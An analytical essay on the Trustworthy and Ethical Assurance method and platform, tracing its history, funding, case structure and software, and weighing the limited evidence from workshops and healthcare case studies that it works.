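York's description of the plan, written before autumn 2023, uses both "trustworthy assurance" and "Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance", so the present name dates from 2023 at the latest. The joint project's main report, *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* (Burr, Arana and colleagues, 2024), uses the present name. Its 17 authors include Leslie, Habli and Porter. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a government team that promotes AI assurance, contributed to the platform and helped write part of the report.

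Burr and colleagues define TEA as a way to communicate reasons and evidence about "some property or goal" of a technology. The earlier definitions specified ethical properties, but the new wording covers any goal, including safety. In this respect the method has moved back towards the general practice it came from, although the report is mostly about fairness.

To show why safety isn't enough, Burr and colleagues imagine a diagnostic tool that is right for 98 patients out of 100, which its developers cite as evidence that it is safe. But if the two wrong predictions are for the only two patients from a particular group, the tool has failed everyone in that group. The report includes two longer case studies about fairness, one on an AI system that helps clinicians predict which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure, and the other on CemrgApp, software for analysing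 images of the heart.

Burr and Leslie do not credit "reflect, act, and justify" in their paper to Leslie's 2019 guide, where the same words appear. In the 2024 report, however, Burr and colleagues attribute the three steps to the government's 2019 guidance on AI ethics and safety, and describe process-based governance as "a grounding for our approach to assurance". Leslie co-wrote the report, so this is good evidence that the formula came from his guide, although the attribution was made after the fact.

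### From healthcare to digital twins

In June 2024, the University of York's *Advancing trust and ethics in AI-enabled and digital healthcare systems* announced that the next phase would be about digital twins. A digital twin is a virtual copy of something physical, such as a heart or a bridge, that stays closely connected to the original so that people can study and improve how it works.

The project's description, *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Twins (TEA-DT)*, identifies different difficulties for digital twins in health, the environment and infrastructure. In health, it is unclear who owns the data and how to keep them private. Environmental twins can cover the globe, which makes fairness harder to judge and brings in the laws of many countries. For infrastructure, engineers have to explain how uncertain a twin's predictions are. The team planned to write model assurance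 cases with people who work on digital twins, compare the cases across the three areas, and use what it learned to improve the platform.

The table shows who paid for each stage, according to the Alan Turing Institute. Burr held the first three grants.

| Period | Funder | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to June 2022 | Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub | The ethical assurance paper and the mental-healthcare report |
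| April to December 2023 | Assuring Autonomy International Programme | Digital health and healthcare |
| March to September 2024 | BRAID, a programme of the Arts and Humanities Research Council | Digital twins |
| From October 2024 | Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, through the CVD-Net programme | Digital twins of the heart and circulation |

Steven Niederer, who co-wrote the 2024 health report, holds the CVD-Net grant, so the newest funding came through someone who already knew the method.

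### What happened to the five elements

The next table compares the elements of a case in the 2022 paper, the November 2022 report, and the platform descriptions that the institute and its partners published from 2024 onwards.

| Purpose | Burr and Leslie, 2022 | Burr and Powell, 2022 | Platform, from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the goal | Top-level normative goal | Goal claim | Goal claim |
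| Describe the system and its setting | Notes attached to the goal | System description and context description | Context, in a starting template |
| Say what must be true of the project or system | Property claims | Property claims | Property claims |
| Explain why the evidence supports a claim | Warrant | None | None listed |
| Say what the evidence shows | Evidential claim | Evidential claim | None listed |
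| Supply the evidence | Evidence | Evidential artefact | Evidence |

On this comparison, the method went from five elements to three basic ones. But the Council of Europe proposal already had the same three parts in 2021, so the three-part version is not simply a later reduction of the original. Burr and Leslie seem to have worked with a fuller version for academic readers and a shorter one for people who would have to use the method.

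The published descriptions do not show that the platform has restored the warrant. Burr and colleagues say in a footnote that a case can have more than the three basic elements, so the software may offer a way to record a warrant, but a beginner who follows the basic instructions would not learn to write one. In the 2024 report's toy example, the evidence that professionals can explain how an AI system works is "survey results from user study", with no explanation of why a survey is a good test of that ability. The example's goal, "The AI system is explainable", is also as vague as "This decision support tool is fair", which Burr and Leslie had rejected.

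There are also few signs that the platform has moved much closer to GSN. Its arrangement of goal, claims and evidence has resembled GSN's from the beginning. Its three basic elements do not include a strategy, the GSN element that explains how several claims together support a goal. The platform can import an existing case only from a file that follows the platform's own conventions. Burr and Leslie had advised using existing standards where possible, to avoid adding to the separate tools they had complained about.

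### Using the platform

The steps below combine the 2024 description of the software with the functions the institute listed in January 2026. The example comes from Burr and Powell. A betting company has an algorithm that predicts which of its customers are problem gamblers, and it wants to show that it can explain the predictions to them.

1. A member of the team creates an account and starts a new case, or imports one from a file or a public web link.
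2. The team chooses an empty case or a template. The "Minimal" template provides a goal, its context and one claim.
3. The team writes the goal, that it can provide an explanation of the predictions to every user of the betting site. The context is that users are verified and over 18.
4. It adds property claims under the goal. One says that customers receive explanations in plain language, and another says that independent auditors review the technical details.
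5. It selects each claim and adds either a more detailed claim or a piece of evidence. The evidence for the first could be the results of workshops in which customers helped to write the explanations.
6. It decides who can view the case, comment on it or edit it. A reviewer can attach a comment to a single element, for example to ask how the company chose the customers for its workshops.
7. If the team wants to, it publishes the case in the "Discover" section, where others can read it and adapt its structure.

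The platform draws the case as a diagram while the team works, but the team still has to do the research, decide what its principle requires and judge whether the evidence is good enough. According to the UK government's catalogue entry for the platform, *Alan Turing Institute and University of York*, a case that involves stakeholders properly may take a lot of time and staff. The entry suggests that organisations scale the work to fit the project.

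The software now does part of what Burr and Leslie proposed in 2021. Teams can build cases in stages, open them to comment and share patterns. Burr and Leslie had imagined building questions into the software to help teams choose and define principles, but the institute offers a curriculum of training modules for this instead. The institute's list of functions does not include filters for different kinds of reader. The institute does promise plugins, which would let other developers add templates and new functions.

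The platform's code is open source, so anyone can also run a copy on their own computers. This could help a company whose evidence is confidential. Burr and Leslie had listed sensitive evidence as an unsolved problem, and suggested showing different layers of a case to different readers. A private copy lets a company control who sees its case, although outsiders still can't check what the company hides.

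### The platform in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026 the institute said it supported the platform's continuing development and maintenance, and listed the CVD-Net programme as the current outside source of support. According to Ecosyste.ms, five people proposed 58 sets of changes to the code in the year to about September 2025, and the project accepted 46 of them. The two people who have proposed the most changes over the project's history do not appear among those who had contributed code by early 2024, so newer developers have probably taken over much of the work.

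The software's version numbers appear to go backwards. The repository's citation file lists version 1.0.0, released on 23 September 2022. But the Alan Turing Institute's later list of changes includes an undated version 0.2.0, in which developers replaced the old "Ethical Assurance Platform" name throughout the code. They also adopted semantic versioning, a convention in which a number below 1.0 means that features may still change. The most likely explanation is that they restarted the numbering when they adopted the convention.

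The lower version number better reflects the software's condition. The Alan Turing Institute's *Versioning Strategy* describes version 1.0.0 as a future release. Before releasing it, the developers want to make the main functions stable, complete the documentation and review the platform's security thoroughly. Until then, the institute considers the platform suitable for research, testing and evaluation.

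## Is there evidence that ethical assurance works?

Burr and Leslie do not claim to have shown that ethical assurance works. They say that the evidence is inconclusive even for older kinds of assurance case, and they list an evaluation of their own method as a next step. They also answer three objections: that companies could misuse the method, that it demands too much work, and that its conclusions are never final.

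### Misuse as ethics-washing

A company could write an assurance case for ethics-washing, which means using ethical language to make a questionable project look respectable. Burr and Leslie reply that an assurance case sets out the whole argument, so critics can find the weak step. The company may then have to improve the argument or face legal action. In a passage quoted in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, the Health Foundation, a UK charity, similarly says that once a team has documented its safety case, others can more easily question the evidence.

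This helps only if critics can see the case and have a reason to read it. The method does not require a company to publish anything, and on the TEA Platform the team decides who can view its case. Safety cases often come with stronger duties. Mark Sujan and Ibrahim Habli (2023) explain in *Changing the patient safety mindset* that regulators in the UK, Norway, Australia and New Zealand require operators of systems such as nuclear power plants to develop, review and maintain safety cases.

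Independent assessors could examine ethical assurance cases even if no law required it, but someone would have to hire them. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the country's AI assurance market.

Burr and Leslie's reply shows how an open case could expose ethics-washing, but not that the method prevents it. A policy-maker who took part in Burr and Powell's 2022 workshops had seen this problem with equality impact assessments, many of which were "little more than a tickbox exercise".

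### Time and cost

Burr and Leslie accept that ethical assurance could be too much work for small companies and public bodies, though they point out that neglecting ethics can cost more than attending to it. They recommend that teams build on what they already do for regulators, and that low-risk projects record their reflections instead of writing an extensive assurance case. They also expect the work to become easier as regulators gain skills and certification schemes provide ready-made evidence.

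In the UK government's catalogue of assurance techniques, the developers concede much of the objection. The Alan Turing Institute and University of York's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* and the Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* both warn that the time and staff a case needs can be a barrier in large or distributed teams. Neither entry estimates the hours or the cost. Scaling the work to the risk helps with a simple project, but a hospital triage tool would still need the full case.

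Distributed teams are a particular difficulty because one organisation may supply the data for a system, another the model and a third the service. Burr and Leslie suggest that each organisation could write its own module of the assurance case and sign a contract making it legally accountable for the claims in that module. They acknowledge that modular cases are an open research question even in safety engineering.

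Workshop participants also questioned how well the method would fit with existing duties. One policy-maker told Burr and Powell that it was compatible with other requirements for digital health products but might overlap with them enough to cause "confusion and overload for developers". A developer wanted to combine it with the clinical safety case and data protection assessment that teams already write.

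### What a reader can conclude from an open case

New evidence can always overturn an ethical assurance case. Burr and Leslie call this "a feature (and not a bug)", because a team that claimed a final answer before anyone had used its technology would be overconfident. The possibility of revision also gives the team a reason to consult other people and build the case in stages.

They are right about this, but readers still have to make decisions. A hospital manager considering buying the triage tool can conclude from a good case that the evidence so far supports the fairness claim in the setting the team describes, but not that the tool will be fair in a different hospital or stay fair. Openness doesn't excuse missing evidence, because a finished argument that might later prove wrong is more useful than one with gaps.

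A team also needs to know when its evidence is good enough. Safety engineers often aim to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and the norms of their industry help them decide what is reasonable. Burr and Leslie say it is unclear whether this approach will transfer to ethics.

A team could partly remedy this by saying in advance what would count against its goal. For example, the triage team could promise to withdraw its fairness claim if the tool missed deteriorating patients much more often in one ethnic group than in another. None of the method's five elements requires such a promise, so a team could keep revising a failing case indefinitely.

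### The record of safety cases

In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft, XV230, in Afghanistan. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had drawn up a safety case for it. An independent reviewer called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", said it was full of errors and missed the main dangers, and concluded that the work had become a paperwork exercise.

Burr and Leslie attribute part of this failure to BAE Systems, whose ethical culture the reviewer had questioned. They argue that assurance can work well only where teams take reflection seriously. This is plausible, but it makes the method harder to test. If culture explains both the successes and the failures, the assurance case itself may contribute little. The Nimrod loss also weakens their reply about ethics-washing, because BAE Systems had put its argument in writing and the reviewer's criticism still came too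 late to save the aircraft.

One disaster can't show whether safety cases help on average. *Safety cases for digital health innovations* (Sujan and Habli, 2021) gives two reasons why this is hard to find out. Regulators usually require safety cases where accidents are severe but rare, so there are too few accidents for a meaningful statistical comparison. Industries also develop their cases in very different ways, so it is hard to tell which parts of the process, or of the culture around it, affect safety.

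Burr and Leslie infer that ethical assurance will face similar difficulties. But the shortage of data may be less serious for some ethical goals. A triage tool assesses many patients, so a hospital could compare the tool's error rates for different groups without waiting for a disaster. The variety of practice is probably a bigger problem in ethics, because teams can choose different goals as well as different processes.

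There is some evidence from healthcare. Sujan, Habli and colleagues called for research on whether safety cases are effective there and what they cost in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016). Liberati, Martin and Lamé studied their use at several sites in *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (2023). Clinical teams struggled to show that they had reduced risks as far as practicable, partly because they found problems that front-line staff had no power to fix. Some teams instead used their safety cases to get senior leaders' attention and ask for resources, but some problems were beyond the leaders' control too.

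A team building an AI system could face the same limit. It might have no authority to collect more data after discovering that a group of patients had been left out.

### The 2022 workshops

Burr and Powell tried the method with several groups. Between January and March 2022, the institute interviewed the leaders of mental health teams at 10 UK universities and held workshops for 25 students, which included building assurance cases on a prototype of the platform. Policy-makers, regulators, developers and researchers attended two separate workshops. People who had used digital mental health technologies met with support from the McPin Foundation, a mental health research charity. They judged claims by a fictional development team and discussed what evidence they would want, but did not build cases.

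The university administrators liked the idea. One called it "bloody brilliant", and another thought it would help staff question companies that gave "very slick presentations". Burr and Powell note that staff would need technical skills to check whether the evidence in a case matched the claims. Students and administrators thought a full case contained too much information to communicate well, and preferred a summary.

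In the most direct test, two mixed groups of professionals each tried to build an assurance case for an imaginary system that advises psychiatrists during consultations, but neither finished.

One group chose fair outcomes for patients as its goal. It claimed that the system would improve mood across demographic groups and planned to support this with results from a clinical trial. It left its claims about dropout and user feedback incomplete.

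The other group wanted to show that the system would improve the judgement of newly qualified psychiatrists. Part of its evidence was positive feedback from the psychiatrists. This is weak evidence, because psychiatrists who rely too heavily on a computer's advice might rate the system highly. The group was itself worried about this tendency, which is called automation bias.

Burr and Powell attribute the difficulty to too little time, unfamiliarity with the method, and the challenge of agreeing on a goal across professions. They think the first two would be easy to fix. The third is more troubling, because Burr and Leslie designed the method to help people with different views reason together.

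Fifteen people answered an anonymous survey after the exercise. Thirteen agreed or strongly agreed that the method would help identify ethical risks, and 12 that it would help communicate that a technology was trustworthy. The rest were undecided. The questions were about what the method would do, so the answers are expectations formed after a short trial.

Participants also raised problems. A developer said that such an open-ended method would make it hard to compare cases from different manufacturers, and a researcher warned that assurance might conflict with profit. Burr and Powell admit that they have no theory of change, meaning an account of how organisations would come to adopt the method. They suggest that public bodies could require an assurance case from companies bidding for contracts.

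The Alan Turing Institute and University of York describe the 2022 report as "showing validation of tool and argument patterns" in their catalogue entry for the platform. That is too strong, because the workshops are evidence that people in several professions saw value in the method, but nobody tested whether it made a system fairer. Burr and Powell say their findings are not generalisable results from scientific experiments.

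### The 2024 health project

For their report on digital health, Burr and colleagues held three more workshops, one with regulators and policy-makers, one with practitioners and one with researchers. They list organisations that took part, including NHS England and the Information Commissioner's Office, but give no attendance figures. They used the workshops to develop the platform and its guidance, not to measure the method's effects.

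Several researchers found it hard to write claims about fairness itself, and tended to describe good project management instead, such as making project leads accountable. A team could therefore fill an assurance case with true claims about its process but show little about how the system treats people. The practitioners reported that companies usually think about ethics only after someone identifies a risk or after a harm threatens their reputation, whereas Burr and Leslie's method depends on starting much earlier.

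The report's two case studies apply the method to real software, although both projects were still under way and neither has a complete assurance case. For the diabetes system, York researchers had used 42,000 patient records from the Bradford area and the 20 variables most often recorded in them. They filled in missing values with the average from other patients.

Burr and colleagues went through the project lifecycle to find choices that a fairness case would have to justify. They found that the York researchers had picked models because they were popular in diabetes research. The researchers had also used their software's default performance measures, accuracy and Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for chance agreement. When calculated for all patients together, neither measure can show whether the system works less well for one group. The method produced good questions, but the case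 study does not report error rates for different groups of patients.

The second case study is about a tool in CemrgApp that measures scar tissue in the heart from magnetic resonance images. The team made six claims to support the goal of fair and equitable use. The team identified the gaps listed in the table, except those for the first and fourth claims, which are inferences.

| Claim about the tool | Evidence the team had | What was missing |
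|---|---|---|
| It reduces variation between operators, which limits the effect of their biases | A study in which results were more reproducible than with visual assessment | A comparison of accuracy between groups of patients |
| Its images help patients take part in decisions | None | Surveys, focus groups or similar studies |
| Its interface is intuitive | An operating protocol written with clinicians, and standard colour schemes | Formal tests with representative users |
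| It is open-source and easily accessible | Public code and a permissive licence | Evidence that clinicians in less well-funded services can use it |
| It needs little computing power | None | A suitable measure |
| It does not discriminate between groups of patients | Training data that were 42% female | Tests of accuracy for other groups, such as elderly patients |

The team was new to assurance cases, and Burr and colleagues say the structure helped its members reflect. Writing the claims also showed the team where it lacked evidence. This is the best direct sign that the method is useful in a real project.

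Close agreement between operators and a nearly balanced dataset are not yet evidence of greater fairness. Operators could agree closely on measurements that are less accurate for one group, and including similar numbers of women and men does not guarantee equal accuracy for both. CemrgApp was also purely a research tool at the time, so the team could not have observed its effects on diagnosis.

### Catalogue listings and uptake

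The platform's inclusion in official catalogues does not show whether ethical assurance works. The developers supplied the descriptions of benefits in the UK government's catalogue. The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI also has an entry for the platform, titled *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, where the OECD states that it has not vetted or endorsed the tools it lists. The entry invites users to describe their experience with the platform but contains no use cases.

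Figures for uptake are also limited. According to Ecosyste.ms, by about September 2025 the platform's code had 29 stars, which work like bookmarks, and eight forks, which are copies that other people can modify. These counts suggest modest interest among programmers, but they don't measure how many teams have built assurance cases, because a team can use the online version without visiting the code repository.

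### Research on similar tools

All the tests of TEA described above came from people who helped develop it. Independent research on other ethics tools suggests what a stronger test would involve. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) analysed 37 publications about evaluations of 27 tools. Most of the evaluations examined usability, typically with small groups in artificial settings. Few tested effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues define as whether using a tool causes the result its designers want.

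The TEA workshops fit this pattern. To test whether TEA works, researchers could ask some hospital teams to build fairness cases while others followed their usual process, then compare how well the finished systems worked for different groups of patients. Berman and colleagues warn that people disagree about how to measure goals such as fairness, so the researchers would need to choose and defend a measure before starting.

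For *Brokering Ethics*, Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl (2025) interviewed 22 people who had used the Data Ethics Canvas in their organisations' work. The Canvas is a single page of questions from the Open Data Institute, a UK non-profit. All of them said it had helped them identify ethical issues. Some said it had stopped a project that was too risky, or had shown them how to make a project acceptable.

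But many participants were unsure whether anyone acted on the issues they found, and they had not formally evaluated how much difference the Canvas made. The sample was probably biased towards the tool, since seven of the interviewees worked for the Open Data Institute and most participants were champions of the Canvas in their organisations.

The institute recorded 3,525 downloads of the Canvas in 2024. Users liked that it fitted on one page, and one said the length of a "playbook" would put them off. Worth and colleagues suggest that designers may have to balance detailed guidance against people's willingness to take part. An assurance case requires much more than the Canvas does, including evidence for each claim, so fewer teams may use TEA, but those that do may work more carefully.
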